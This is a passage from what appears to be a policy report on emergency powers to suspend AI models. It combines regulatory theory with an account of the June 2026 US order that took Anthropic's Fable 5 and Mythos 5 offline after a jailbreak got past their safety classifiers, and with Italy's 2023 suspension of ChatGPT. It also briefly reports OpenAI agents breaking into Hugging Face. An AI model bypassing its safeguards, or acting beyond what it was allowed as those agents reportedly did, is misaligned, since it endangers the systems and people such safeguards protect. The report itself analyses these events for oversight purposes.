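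### Fear of blame

The idea that blame matters more than credit comes from the study of elected politicians. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that they mainly want to avoid blame for unpopular actions and care much less about getting credit for popular ones. He attributed this to a "negativity bias" among voters, who are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains.

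Both a disaster and a suspension cause losses, so the effect of negativity bias depends on which losses are visible and when. Customers notice the loss of a service the same day and know whom to complain to, whereas a prevented disaster has no visible victims. Until a disaster happens, an official can therefore expect most complaints to come from acting, so the bias favours inaction. This reverses once a disaster has produced visible victims.

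Weaver listed the strategies that politicians use to avoid blame, and officials with an emergency power can use most of them too. They can keep a suspension off the agenda, pass the decision to another agency, or find a scapegoat, all of which make them less likely to be blamed for a missed emergency. Korea's emergency shutdown law makes it especially easy to shift responsibility, because every central agency can say that another was better placed to act. Politicians also "jump on the bandwagon" once opinion has turned, and an official who does the same will order a suspension once it is widely demanded, whether or not the evidence has changed.

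In Weaver's account, politicians give up discretion to avoid blame, even when keeping it would give them chances to claim credit. Officials who never use a power they "may" use might therefore welcome a law under which they "must" use it, since nobody could then blame them for the choice.

This may also apply to officials who are not politicians, since Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) discuss blame avoidance among officeholders generally and define their losses in terms of whatever goals they pursue in a public career. There is also some evidence that officials have reason to worry about blame. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* reports a study by Donald Moynihan and Poul Nielsen in which elected officials who saw performance data became more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the data showed poor results. An AI authority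 judged this way can expect little credit for a year without incidents. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, adds that politics dominated by negative messages tends to end in stalemate, but he is writing about policymaking, and this may apply less to emergency orders, which need no majority.

Some evidence suggests that officials overrate the danger of blame. In experiments, Miller and Reeves (*Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*) found that citizens think better of an executive who accepts responsibility for a crisis than of one who deflects it. But even if officials learned this, they wouldn't necessarily act sooner, because accepting responsibility would reduce the blame for a missed emergency as well as for a needless suspension. If both fell by half, the threshold for acting would stay at 40 per cent.

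### Several audiences

Blame can come from several audiences. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by a network of multiple audiences. An AI authority's audiences would include developers, the businesses that depend on their models, legislators, judges and independent scientists. After the same suspension, the scientists can see the authority as competent while the businesses see it as reckless.

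On this view, M and F are sums over all these groups, and the threshold depends on whose support the authority most needs. An office that needs its budget renewed will listen to legislators. An office that has had two orders overturned in court will worry more about judges, and may demand more evidence than the law requires before it issues another.

The weakness of the reputation theory is that it can explain almost any decision after the fact. Its supporters can attribute action to the authority's concern for its reputation with the public, and inaction to concern for its reputation with industry. To test the theory, researchers would have to name the decisive audience in advance, then check whether the authority's behaviour changed when that audience's opinion did.

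### Regulators who avoid complaints

The economist Clare Leaver offers a more exact theory, with testable predictions. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2007) shows how a firm can exploit a regulator's fear of criticism without bribing anyone. "Minimal squawk" means that regulators choose whatever will provoke the least criticism.

Her example is a commission that regulates an electricity company. The company's costs are equally likely to be low or high, and only the company knows which they are. The commission can be tough, by opening a formal review to cut the company's revenue, or generous, by doing nothing. Toughness is right only when costs are low. Regulators receive some evidence about the costs, which able regulators read correctly more often than less able ones. Regulators know their own ability. They want to decide correctly, but they also want to look able to future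 employers and professional peers, who have to infer their ability from whatever decisions come to light.

The company prefers generous decisions whatever they cost, so it announces that it will publicise any tough decision that turns out to be wrong and say nothing about generous ones.

Suppose able regulators read the evidence correctly 90 per cent of the time and less able ones 60 per cent, that there are equally many of each, and that outsiders expect all of them to follow their evidence. If a tough decision proves right, outsiders will put the chance that the regulator is able at 60 per cent (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.6). If it proves wrong, they will put it at 20 per cent (0.1 divided by 0.1 + 0.4). If the regulator does nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether that was right, so their estimate stays at 50 per cent. A less able regulator whose evidence favours toughness can therefore expect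 an average estimate of 44 per cent from being tough and 50 per cent from doing nothing. An able regulator can expect 56 per cent from being tough, and so has no reason to hold back.

Less able regulators who care enough about their reputation will sometimes do nothing even when their evidence favours a review. They won't do so every time, because outsiders would then take any review as proof of ability, and a less able regulator could gain by opening one. The result is too few reviews, even though nobody is corrupt and everybody would rather make the right decision. The bias disappears if outsiders learn whether decisions to do nothing were right, as well as decisions to review, because less able regulators can then no longer hide their mistakes by doing nothing.

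The theory fits AI fairly well. The developer knows most about its own model and can publish test results that make a suspension look foolish, while a mistaken decision to leave the model alone stays hidden as long as nothing goes wrong. But a disaster would expose the official's mistake to everyone, while an electricity customer who pays slightly too much may never notice. Leaver's mechanism should therefore be strongest for dangers whose harm is slow, scattered or hard to trace to a model.

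In Leaver's model, less able regulators would instead be too tough if an informed party publicised only their mistakenly generous decisions. A well-informed rival developer or victims' group could have this effect on an AI authority.

To test the theory, Leaver examined 99 American electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. She reasoned that commissioners with short terms care more about their reputation because they will soon need another job. If commissioners skip reviews to avoid complaints, longer terms should lead to more reviews when costs are falling. If companies corrupt their regulators, longer terms should lead to fewer reviews, because corrupt relationships take time to build.

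Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the probability of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points where costs had fallen most, and there was no effect where costs had risen most. An extra year in the term was also associated with a saving of about $20 a year for the average household.

Leaver recognises that commissioners with longer terms may review more companies because they are more experienced. She replies that when states shortened the terms, the share of companies under review dropped abruptly, by about 20 percentage points, although the commissioners had not suddenly lost their experience. The records also often don't show whether the company or the commission asked for a review. The lower prices suggest that commissions asked for most of the extra reviews, since companies ask for reviews to raise prices.

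The study is good evidence that corruption isn't the main explanation in this industry, and somewhat weaker evidence that fear of complaints is. It is an even weaker guide to emergencies, since a price review takes months and nobody dies if it starts late. If the result does carry over, we should expect an AI authority to be slower to order a suspension when its leaders are on short contracts and will soon be looking for work among their professional peers. Leaver doesn't conclude that regulators should serve for life, because her data can't show how much corruption very long terms would invite.

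### Waiting for better evidence

Officials who hold back may only be waiting to learn more, and sometimes they are right to wait. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models the approval of new medicines as an "optimal stopping problem", in which the regulator learns about a product over time, under varying political pressure, and has to choose when to stop learning and decide. Carpenter uses the model to argue that large firms may appear to enjoy a regulator's protection even when they have not captured the regulator. Gentle treatment of a big AI developer is therefore not proof that the developer has captured its regulator.

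In the example above, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous and a one-week test would settle the question. Suspending the model immediately has an expected net benefit of $6 billion, which is the $8 billion of expected harm averted minus the $2 billion cost. An official who waits for the test incurs that cost only if the model proves dangerous, which raises the expected net benefit to $7.8 billion, provided the disaster doesn't happen during the week. Waiting is therefore better as long as a dangerous model has less than about a 23 per cent chance of causing the disaster before the test ends.

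The case for waiting is much weaker if the official can suspend the model just during the test. If a week's suspension costs $200 million, leaving the model running is better only when the chance of disaster that week is below about 2.3 per cent.

These figures hold only if the test can change the decision and ends on a known date. Otherwise, waiting has no value to the public. The evidence can also go out of date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that developers update their models almost weekly, so a careful test may describe a version that customers no longer use.

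Some officials who fear blame may prefer not to ask for a test of an AI system, because the result could be ambiguous. A conclusive result would help them, since it would either remove the worry or make it likely that intervening would be vindicated. An ambiguous result leaves the danger about as probable as before but creates a written record that the official was warned. If that record raises the chance of harm being traced to the official from one half to certainty, it doubles the blame the official can expect for doing nothing. Ball observes that researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, so many test results are likely to be ambiguous.

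When a drug regulator delays approving a medicine, patients can't buy it, so the delay protects them from its side effects but also deprives them of its benefits. But if an AI authority delays stopping a model that is already in use, the model keeps running. The same reluctance to decide makes the drug regulator too strict and the AI authority too lenient. Evidence that drug regulators are cautious therefore doesn't show that an AI authority would be quick to intervene.

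### Dependence on the developer's knowledge

The analysis so far assumes that the official knows p, the probability of disaster. In practice someone has to estimate it, and the people best able to do so usually work for the developer. Ball lists tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility, including monitoring users for illicit requests and researching how to control models. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, notes that agencies without the expertise to regulate a new technology turn to the regulated industry for guidance.

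Suppose an authority's own staff put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and the developer's engineers put it at 1 per cent. The public threshold of 2.5 per cent lies between them, so the decision depends on whom the official believes. The developer benefits from a low estimate, but its engineers have seen far more of the model and may be right. An official who can't judge the technical argument will find it easier to defend accepting the engineers' view than overruling them.

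Depending on the company for information also gives the official a reason to stay on good terms with it. Where developers voluntarily give the government early access to models, as in the United States, an official who suspends one model might learn less about the next, and could reasonably weigh that loss when deciding whether to suspend. Holding back for this reason would serve the public interest if the information were valuable enough, but the official's need for the information also gives the developer leverage over the authority.

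A regulator that depends on firms for information makes different mistakes with large firms than with small ones. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, model a regulator who must approve or reject a product that the firm understands better. When firms test their products only briefly before applying, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large firms and to reject good ones from small firms. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. They found support for the model in American drug approvals. Frontier developers are large, and they release new models every few months, which looks more like brief testing. If so, an AI authority would be most likely to miss dangers at the companies it most needs to watch. However, the model concerns approval before sale, and an authority with an emergency power can revise its view afterwards.

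Ignorance can also make officials overreact. Dickinson describes how, from the printing press to ChatGPT, people have repeatedly marveled at a new technology, then feared it, then legislated against it. His examples concern lawmakers more than officials, and he uses them to argue for relying on general law. But an official who can't tell a harmless fault from a dangerous one has little basis for questioning either public alarm or a developer's reassurance. An independent source of expertise, such as the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, would help with both problems.

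### What an emergency order reveals

Stigma is the damage an emergency measure does to the reputation of the firm it names or the authority that takes it, because outsiders draw conclusions from the measure itself. Banks face a similar stigma when they borrow from a central bank in a crisis, since other banks may take the loan as a sign of weakness.

An official who signs an emergency order will look worse for it, even if the order was correct, because an emergency suggests that ordinary supervision has failed. Legislators will ask why the authority allowed the model to be released, or why its inspectors didn't notice the problem earlier. Suppose half of all authorities supervise well and half badly, and that a good one needs an emergency order in 2 per cent of years and a bad one in 10 per cent. Someone who knows only that an authority has issued an order should then raise their estimate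 of the chance that it supervises badly from 50 to 83 per cent (10 divided by 10 + 2).

The inference is so damaging because orders are rare. If authorities of both kinds also routinely issued short precautionary orders, so that the figures were 32 and 40 per cent, the chance of bad supervision given an order would be only 56 per cent. The stigma can therefore sustain itself, because authorities that avoid orders for fear of appearing to admit failure keep orders rare. No routine use exists yet under a new law, so the first order may be the hardest to issue.

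Customers and investors may draw a similar inference about the developer, concluding from the suspension of one model that its others are unsafe too, and leave. That raises the true cost of the suspension above the value of the lost service. If the cost rose from $2 billion to $6 billion, the public threshold would rise from 2.5 to 7.5 per cent, and an official who held back at 5 per cent would be right to do so.

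Stigma may not always discourage officials from acting. An authority that critics consider inattentive may gain from issuing an order, because they would see it as a sign of vigilance. Outsiders' conclusions depend on what they already believed about the authority, so the theory predicts reluctance mainly where people expect good supervision to prevent emergencies. Only measurement can show how large the effect is, and most of the measurements come from banking.

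### The severe power held in reserve

The best-known argument that an unused power can still have an effect is Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which describes enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators start at the base with persuasion. If a firm doesn't cooperate, they move up to warnings, then to penalties, and at the top they can suspend or revoke its licence. They return to cooperation when the firm complies. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the severity of the sanction at the top lets regulators rely mostly on persuasion, so a regulator with a severe power may hardly ever need to use it.

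The developer's decision also has a threshold. Suppose repairing a dangerous fault would cost it $50 million and a suspension would cost it $1 billion. The developer will make the repair if it thinks the chance of suspension is above 5 per cent, so even a reluctant official can prompt it. The power has then succeeded without being used, and a law that pushed the official to issue more orders would gain little.

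The developer can also work out the official's threshold. If it believes the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, and knows that an official in ordinary times won't act below 40 per cent, it will put the chance of suspension near zero and save its $50 million. Making the sanction more severe doesn't necessarily help, and beyond some point it weakens the deterrent. A longer or wider suspension would hurt the developer more, but it would also provoke more complaints from customers and so raise F, which makes the official less willing to order it.

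Ayres and Braithwaite argued that an agency whose only sanction is drastic will use it only in extraordinary cases, and that firms know this. They proposed a range of intermediate sanctions, so that the regulator always has a next step it would plausibly take. By that reasoning, a power to bar certain users or cap requests makes an authority more credible than a power to disconnect a data centre does.

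The argument is weaker still in AI emergencies, for two reasons. The pyramid assumes that a regulator who was too trusting once can be stricter the next time, but after a large enough disaster that would be too late to help. Deterrence also works only on a company that knows about the danger and can remove it. OpenAI did not choose to have its agents break into Hugging Face in July 2026, and no threat of suspension could have deterred the attack once it was under way. An earlier threat could still have given the company a reason to build a stronger test environment, if its managers had believed the threat.

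## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

In June 2026, about a day after a warning, the US Commerce Department issued an order that took two of the world's most capable AI models offline. Most of the theories above predict that officials will hesitate. The models belonged to Anthropic, which was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed came from the danger and how much from the company's poor standing.

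### The dispute before the order

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain, and Hegseth formally declared it a "supply chain risk" on 3 March. The Pentagon then ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in military work. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the first US business to receive this designation. The designation restricts what the military and its suppliers may use, so Claude stayed on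 sale to everyone else.

Relations improved in April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic first gave the model only to selected American companies, to repair their own systems, and then widened the group. Herrera and Nolan report that officials approved a list of 111 more organisations, but Anthropic later added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. The White House says it then threatened Anthropic with export controls. A source close to the company told Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic cut the firm off without any such threat. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly already pressing for emergency export controls before the June release, and therefore before the fault that prompted the order.

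### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests).

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week and found a jailbreak, a way around some of its safeguards, which Amazon reported to Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier developer's models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios'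 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to an Anthropic source, at 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to make either model available to users abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models from all customers by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed online.

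Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. The government first eased the controls on 26 June. In a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff, but he left Fable restricted and reserved the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July after about 18 days offline. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier now blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

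### The two accounts

The fullest public statement of the government's case came from David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science advisers and formerly the administration's lead on AI. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the start of his post, which he says reflects what he believes to be true after talking with people inside and outside government. Sacks had by then stepped back from day-to-day work, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), so his account is at least partly second-hand. Anthropic gave its account on the night of the order in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Where these accounts leave gaps, the table uses remarks by unnamed officials and company sources.

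| Question | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It could make a cyber weapon usable | It was narrow and exposed a few known, minor software flaws that other public models could also find |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Officials asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or pull the model, and he refused | It did not refuse to resolve the issue |
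| Had the government accepted the release? | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway | The government had explicitly approved the release |
| Did China play a part? | By one report, officials also suspected that a China-linked group had reached Mythos | Officials did not raise this in the talks about the jailbreak |
| Was there a link to earlier disputes? | None | The company publicly called the order a misunderstanding |

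The accounts of the refusal may be compatible. Anthropic could have been willing to work on a fix but unwilling to withdraw Fable that afternoon. An official under time pressure might call that a refusal, while the company would regard it as a technical disagreement. One source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and met no objection, which is a weaker claim than saying the government had approved the release.

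Much of the evidence remains unpublished. The Commerce Department did not release its first letter, but Bloomberg obtained it and published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The letter does not explain the danger, and the government has disclosed no specific national-security finding, as Perez noted in October. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* cites a Politico report that officials told Amodei the NSA had verified the jailbreak, but outsiders cannot check the NSA's reasoning. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. But Anthropic had given her the report, and she may not have known what else the officials had seen.

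### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter. The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). It had never before applied one to every foreign national in the world.

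Lutnick cited two legal bases. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation on military intelligence that covers specific countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review finds the second basis odd because the letter covered citizens of every country and identified no use by military intelligence.

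Even if both models are controlled technology, the department must show that letting someone use them is an export. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Rozenshtein argues that a model's weights are the clearest example of such technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a question. A control on the weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary customers.

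To reach the customers, the department could argue that access to a running model releases the technology behind it, but its own guidance weighs against this. In a 2016 rule, it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Its best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers to a vast number of questions. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of software that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review reasons that if the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make providing object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make providing access to a model one.

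Alternatively, the department could treat the model's answers as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool. Most of Fable's answers give no such help. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the department would therefore also have to argue that the safeguards could not be trusted to catch the dangerous answers, which the two sides dispute. The letter also named the models rather than any category of answer.

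In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. This suggests that members doubted existing law covered such use, though legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) calls the government's case persuasive, arguing that a regulator worried about leaking a capability should stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. This is a good argument for precaution, but it assumes that an export was involved.

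Doubts about the order's legality did not delay the shutdown. Anthropic could have kept the models online and argued its case in court, but its staff might have faced criminal charges if it had lost. A legally doubtful power can therefore be as effective for a few weeks as a clearly lawful one, if the penalty for disobeying an order that turns out to be lawful is severe enough.

### What the shutdown cost

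The best-documented customer grievance comes from Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds tools for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its complaint, which describes the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion had an incentive to describe the harm strongly, since plaintiffs who want an injunction generally have to show that it is irreparable. Fable had been on the market for only three days, but Legion argues that AI moves so quickly that a company cannot regain the ground it loses in a few weeks.

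Security teams also lost a tool for finding and fixing software flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If the models were helping defenders more than attackers, the shutdown may have made software less secure while it lasted.

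The order came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares. Herrera and Nolan called the controls an existential threat. That threat passed within three weeks, and neither the company nor the government has put a figure on the lost revenue. Some burdens will last longer. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. It also promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, staff to work beside official evaluators, and computing power for joint research, though part of this continued earlier cooperation.

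The effect on the rest of the industry depends on whether customers expect another such order. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quotes Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, who thought the order would be bad news for American technology firms if it proved more than temporary. Foreign customers have the most reason to worry, because they were the ones the letter named.

### Why officials acted so quickly

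Government officials could have sent the same letter weeks earlier, when the NSA was reportedly asking for controls, or when they learned the release date. They waited until Amazon's warning arrived, which suggests that the warning influenced their decision more than any new view of Anthropic did.

In the previous section's blame formula, with illustrative numbers, an official in ordinary times would act only if the chance of a disaster exceeded 40 per cent. Here senior officials had heard from Amazon's chief executive and at least five other companies, so if an attack had followed, investigators would certainly have traced the failure to them. The NSA's reported verification also made it more likely that events would vindicate an order. If the chance of the failure being traced to them rises from one half to certainty and the chance of vindication rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the threshold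 falls from 40 to 10 per cent. If an unnecessary order against an unpopular company also brings only half the usual blame, the threshold falls to 5 per cent.

Because of the warning, officials also did not have to depend on the developer's judgement. Amodei told them that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same, but this did not change their minds. Whether or not they were right to overrule the company, they could do so within hours because they had Amazon and the NSA to rely on.

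The law also made the order easy to issue, since an is-informed letter requires no hearing, public comment period or published reasons. But the letter was poorly suited to the danger. Its terms allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable, including the jailbreak, while barring a British hospital from using it at all. The letter removed the danger that officials described only because Anthropic couldn't separate American users from foreign ones. A company that could verify nationality could have complied in full and left the fault in place for American users.

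The letter also did not specify what Anthropic had to fix. The requirement was to stay in force until the department replaced or withdrew it, and the administration had only just begun to work out thresholds for dangerous hacking abilities under Executive Order 14409. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that it might be enough for Anthropic to change its attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". The company eventually blocked one technique and made some promises. This was a sensible outcome, but Anthropic could not have known from the order that these steps would be enough.

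### OpenAI's delay, obtained by request

While Fable was offline, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI staggered the release in late June and made the model generally available around 9 July, according to news reports Perez cites. OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable. The voluntary agreements behind the request dated from August 2024, and Anthropic had signed one too, so the two companies had much the same formal position at the start.

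The request was less disruptive to the public than the order, because it delayed a product customers had never had, while the order removed one that Legion and others were using. The request was also harder to challenge in court. A company that has agreed to wait has no order to contest, and its customers can hardly sue over a model nobody has sold them yet. If officials find requests this convenient, they may come to rely on them.

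There is a little evidence that the order made the request harder for OpenAI to refuse. One person familiar with the events told Axios that companies would not defy the White House after what had happened to Anthropic. But OpenAI may have complied because it shared some of the government's worries, or because it thought good relations were worth a two-week delay.

### Necessity, overreaction or retaliation

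The case that the order was necessary starts with the credibility of Amazon's warning. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a crackdown, so it had little reason to exaggerate. Officials then asked Anthropic to act before they used their legal powers. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* adds that if users could easily get past Fable's safeguards, the model might pose the kind of risk that would prompt intervention in other industries.

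Anthropic's later tests weaken this case. The company reports that all eight other models it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI, could produce the same attack demonstration that had alarmed officials. If so, attackers could still get elsewhere anything they lost when Fable was withdrawn. Anthropic chose and ran these tests itself, but several of the models belong to rivals, and outsiders with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

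One gap in the safeguards suggests that there may be others, and Fable's underlying model is far more capable than the eight in the comparison. Officials could fairly say this in reply, though it isn't clear that they did. A stop of a few days to look for a worse gap would have been defensible even if the first proved trivial, but 18 days is harder to justify on that ground. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's experts had no serious objection to the version that it had forced offline. The centre's findings are known only from Anthropic's summary, so the dates of its tests and any reservations it had are unknown.

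The department could also have issued a narrower order, giving Anthropic a week to block the technique while Fable stayed online under closer monitoring. Axios reported, citing its sources, that the pace of events and a clash of personalities led the government to take a blunt measure in haste. On the public evidence, the order looks broader and longer-lasting than necessary. Whether it was completely a false alarm depends on what the NSA knew.

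Whether the order was retaliation depends on the government's motive, and the circumstances are suspicious. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Months earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that in August, in the supply-chain dispute, a federal judge in California struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations as an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly.

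That finding concerned a different department acting under a different law in March. It makes a hostile motive in June more plausible but doesn't establish one. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September, but its ruling did not fully vindicate the government. The majority held that this statute depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), so it did not need to find fault with Anthropic's motives. By November Anthropic had challenged the ruling, and the designation remained in force.

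Several facts suggest that the order was not part of a plan to punish Anthropic. The White House had helped to repair relations in the spring, approved a long list of foreign users and let the June release go ahead. The warning came from an investor in Anthropic. The government lifted the order once it had a modest technical fix, when it could have kept Anthropic's best products off the market until after its share listing. Sacks and a White House official both denied any link to the earlier fights, but this is weak evidence because they would have denied a link in either case.

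The government's treatment of Anthropic's rivals would be the best evidence of its motive, but that evidence is mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although it could reportedly do what Fable had done in Amazon's tests. An official told Axios that no other model matched Mythos, and that any model that did would also have to go through the administration. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is consistent with that policy. But it came after critics had accused the government of singling out Anthropic, so officials may have made it partly to answer them.

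Officials probably believed the warning and distrusted the company, and their distrust affected how they weighed its technical defence. One official told Axios that colleagues who had wanted to give Anthropic a chance were now questioning that, and said, "They screwed us." An official who says that may sincerely fear a cyberattack, but is unlikely to give the company the benefit of the doubt. A developer on better terms with the White House might have been given the weekend to respond.

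### Since the order

No court appears to have decided whether using a model remotely is an export. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion asked a judge in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of what Legion wanted the court to undo. Short emergency orders will often end before a court can review them, and the department could send a similar letter without first winning in court.

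Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun to draft a common scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how much a technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same would bear directly on the score. The draft scale is voluntary, and the companies it would grade are helping to write it.

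No second order of this kind against an AI model has become public. That is weak evidence that none has been issued, because the department doesn't publish is-informed letters. This order became public because Anthropic had to explain to its customers why two models had gone offline. A developer that received a similar letter about an unreleased model would not have to give customers such an explanation.

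## Suspensions of AI services by privacy, transport and communications regulators

Several authorities had stopped AI services before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, mostly under laws unrelated to dangerous models. Some took only days to act. Many of the services were foreign, and the authorities usually blocked access in one country or state while the model kept running elsewhere.

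### ChatGPT in Italy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. A chatbot can't serve people without processing their data, so a ban effectively suspends the service.

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that names, email addresses and partial card details might also have been visible. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the fault from the press and opened an inquiry, according to its later decision to fine the company (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, 2024). On 30 March, the Garante's president signed an urgent order barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked Italian users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

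The president signed the order alone, without waiting for the four-member panel to meet, as the Garante's internal rules allow in urgent cases. The order would have lapsed unless the panel ratified it at its next meeting, due within 30 days. The panel ratified it on 8 April. Carlo Blengino, in a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on an Italian mailing list, objected that the order never explained its extraordinary urgency.

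Most of the Garante's complaints concerned practices that predated the leak. OpenAI had not properly told people that it was collecting their data, had shown no legal basis for training on it, sometimes produced false statements about them, and did not check users' ages. The leak seems to have done more to draw attention to these practices than to justify the order.

Within days, OpenAI offered to cooperate. On 11 April, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, none of which concerned the software fault. The Garante promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. These seven required a notice about training data, tools for objecting to its use and for correcting or erasing it, a different legal basis for training, and an age check based on the age users declared. The other two, a plan for real age verification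 and a publicity campaign, had later deadlines.

ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned on 28 April. It had been offline for about four weeks. OpenAI had met some conditions only loosely. For example, it said it was still researching how to correct false information, and gave people a form and an email address.

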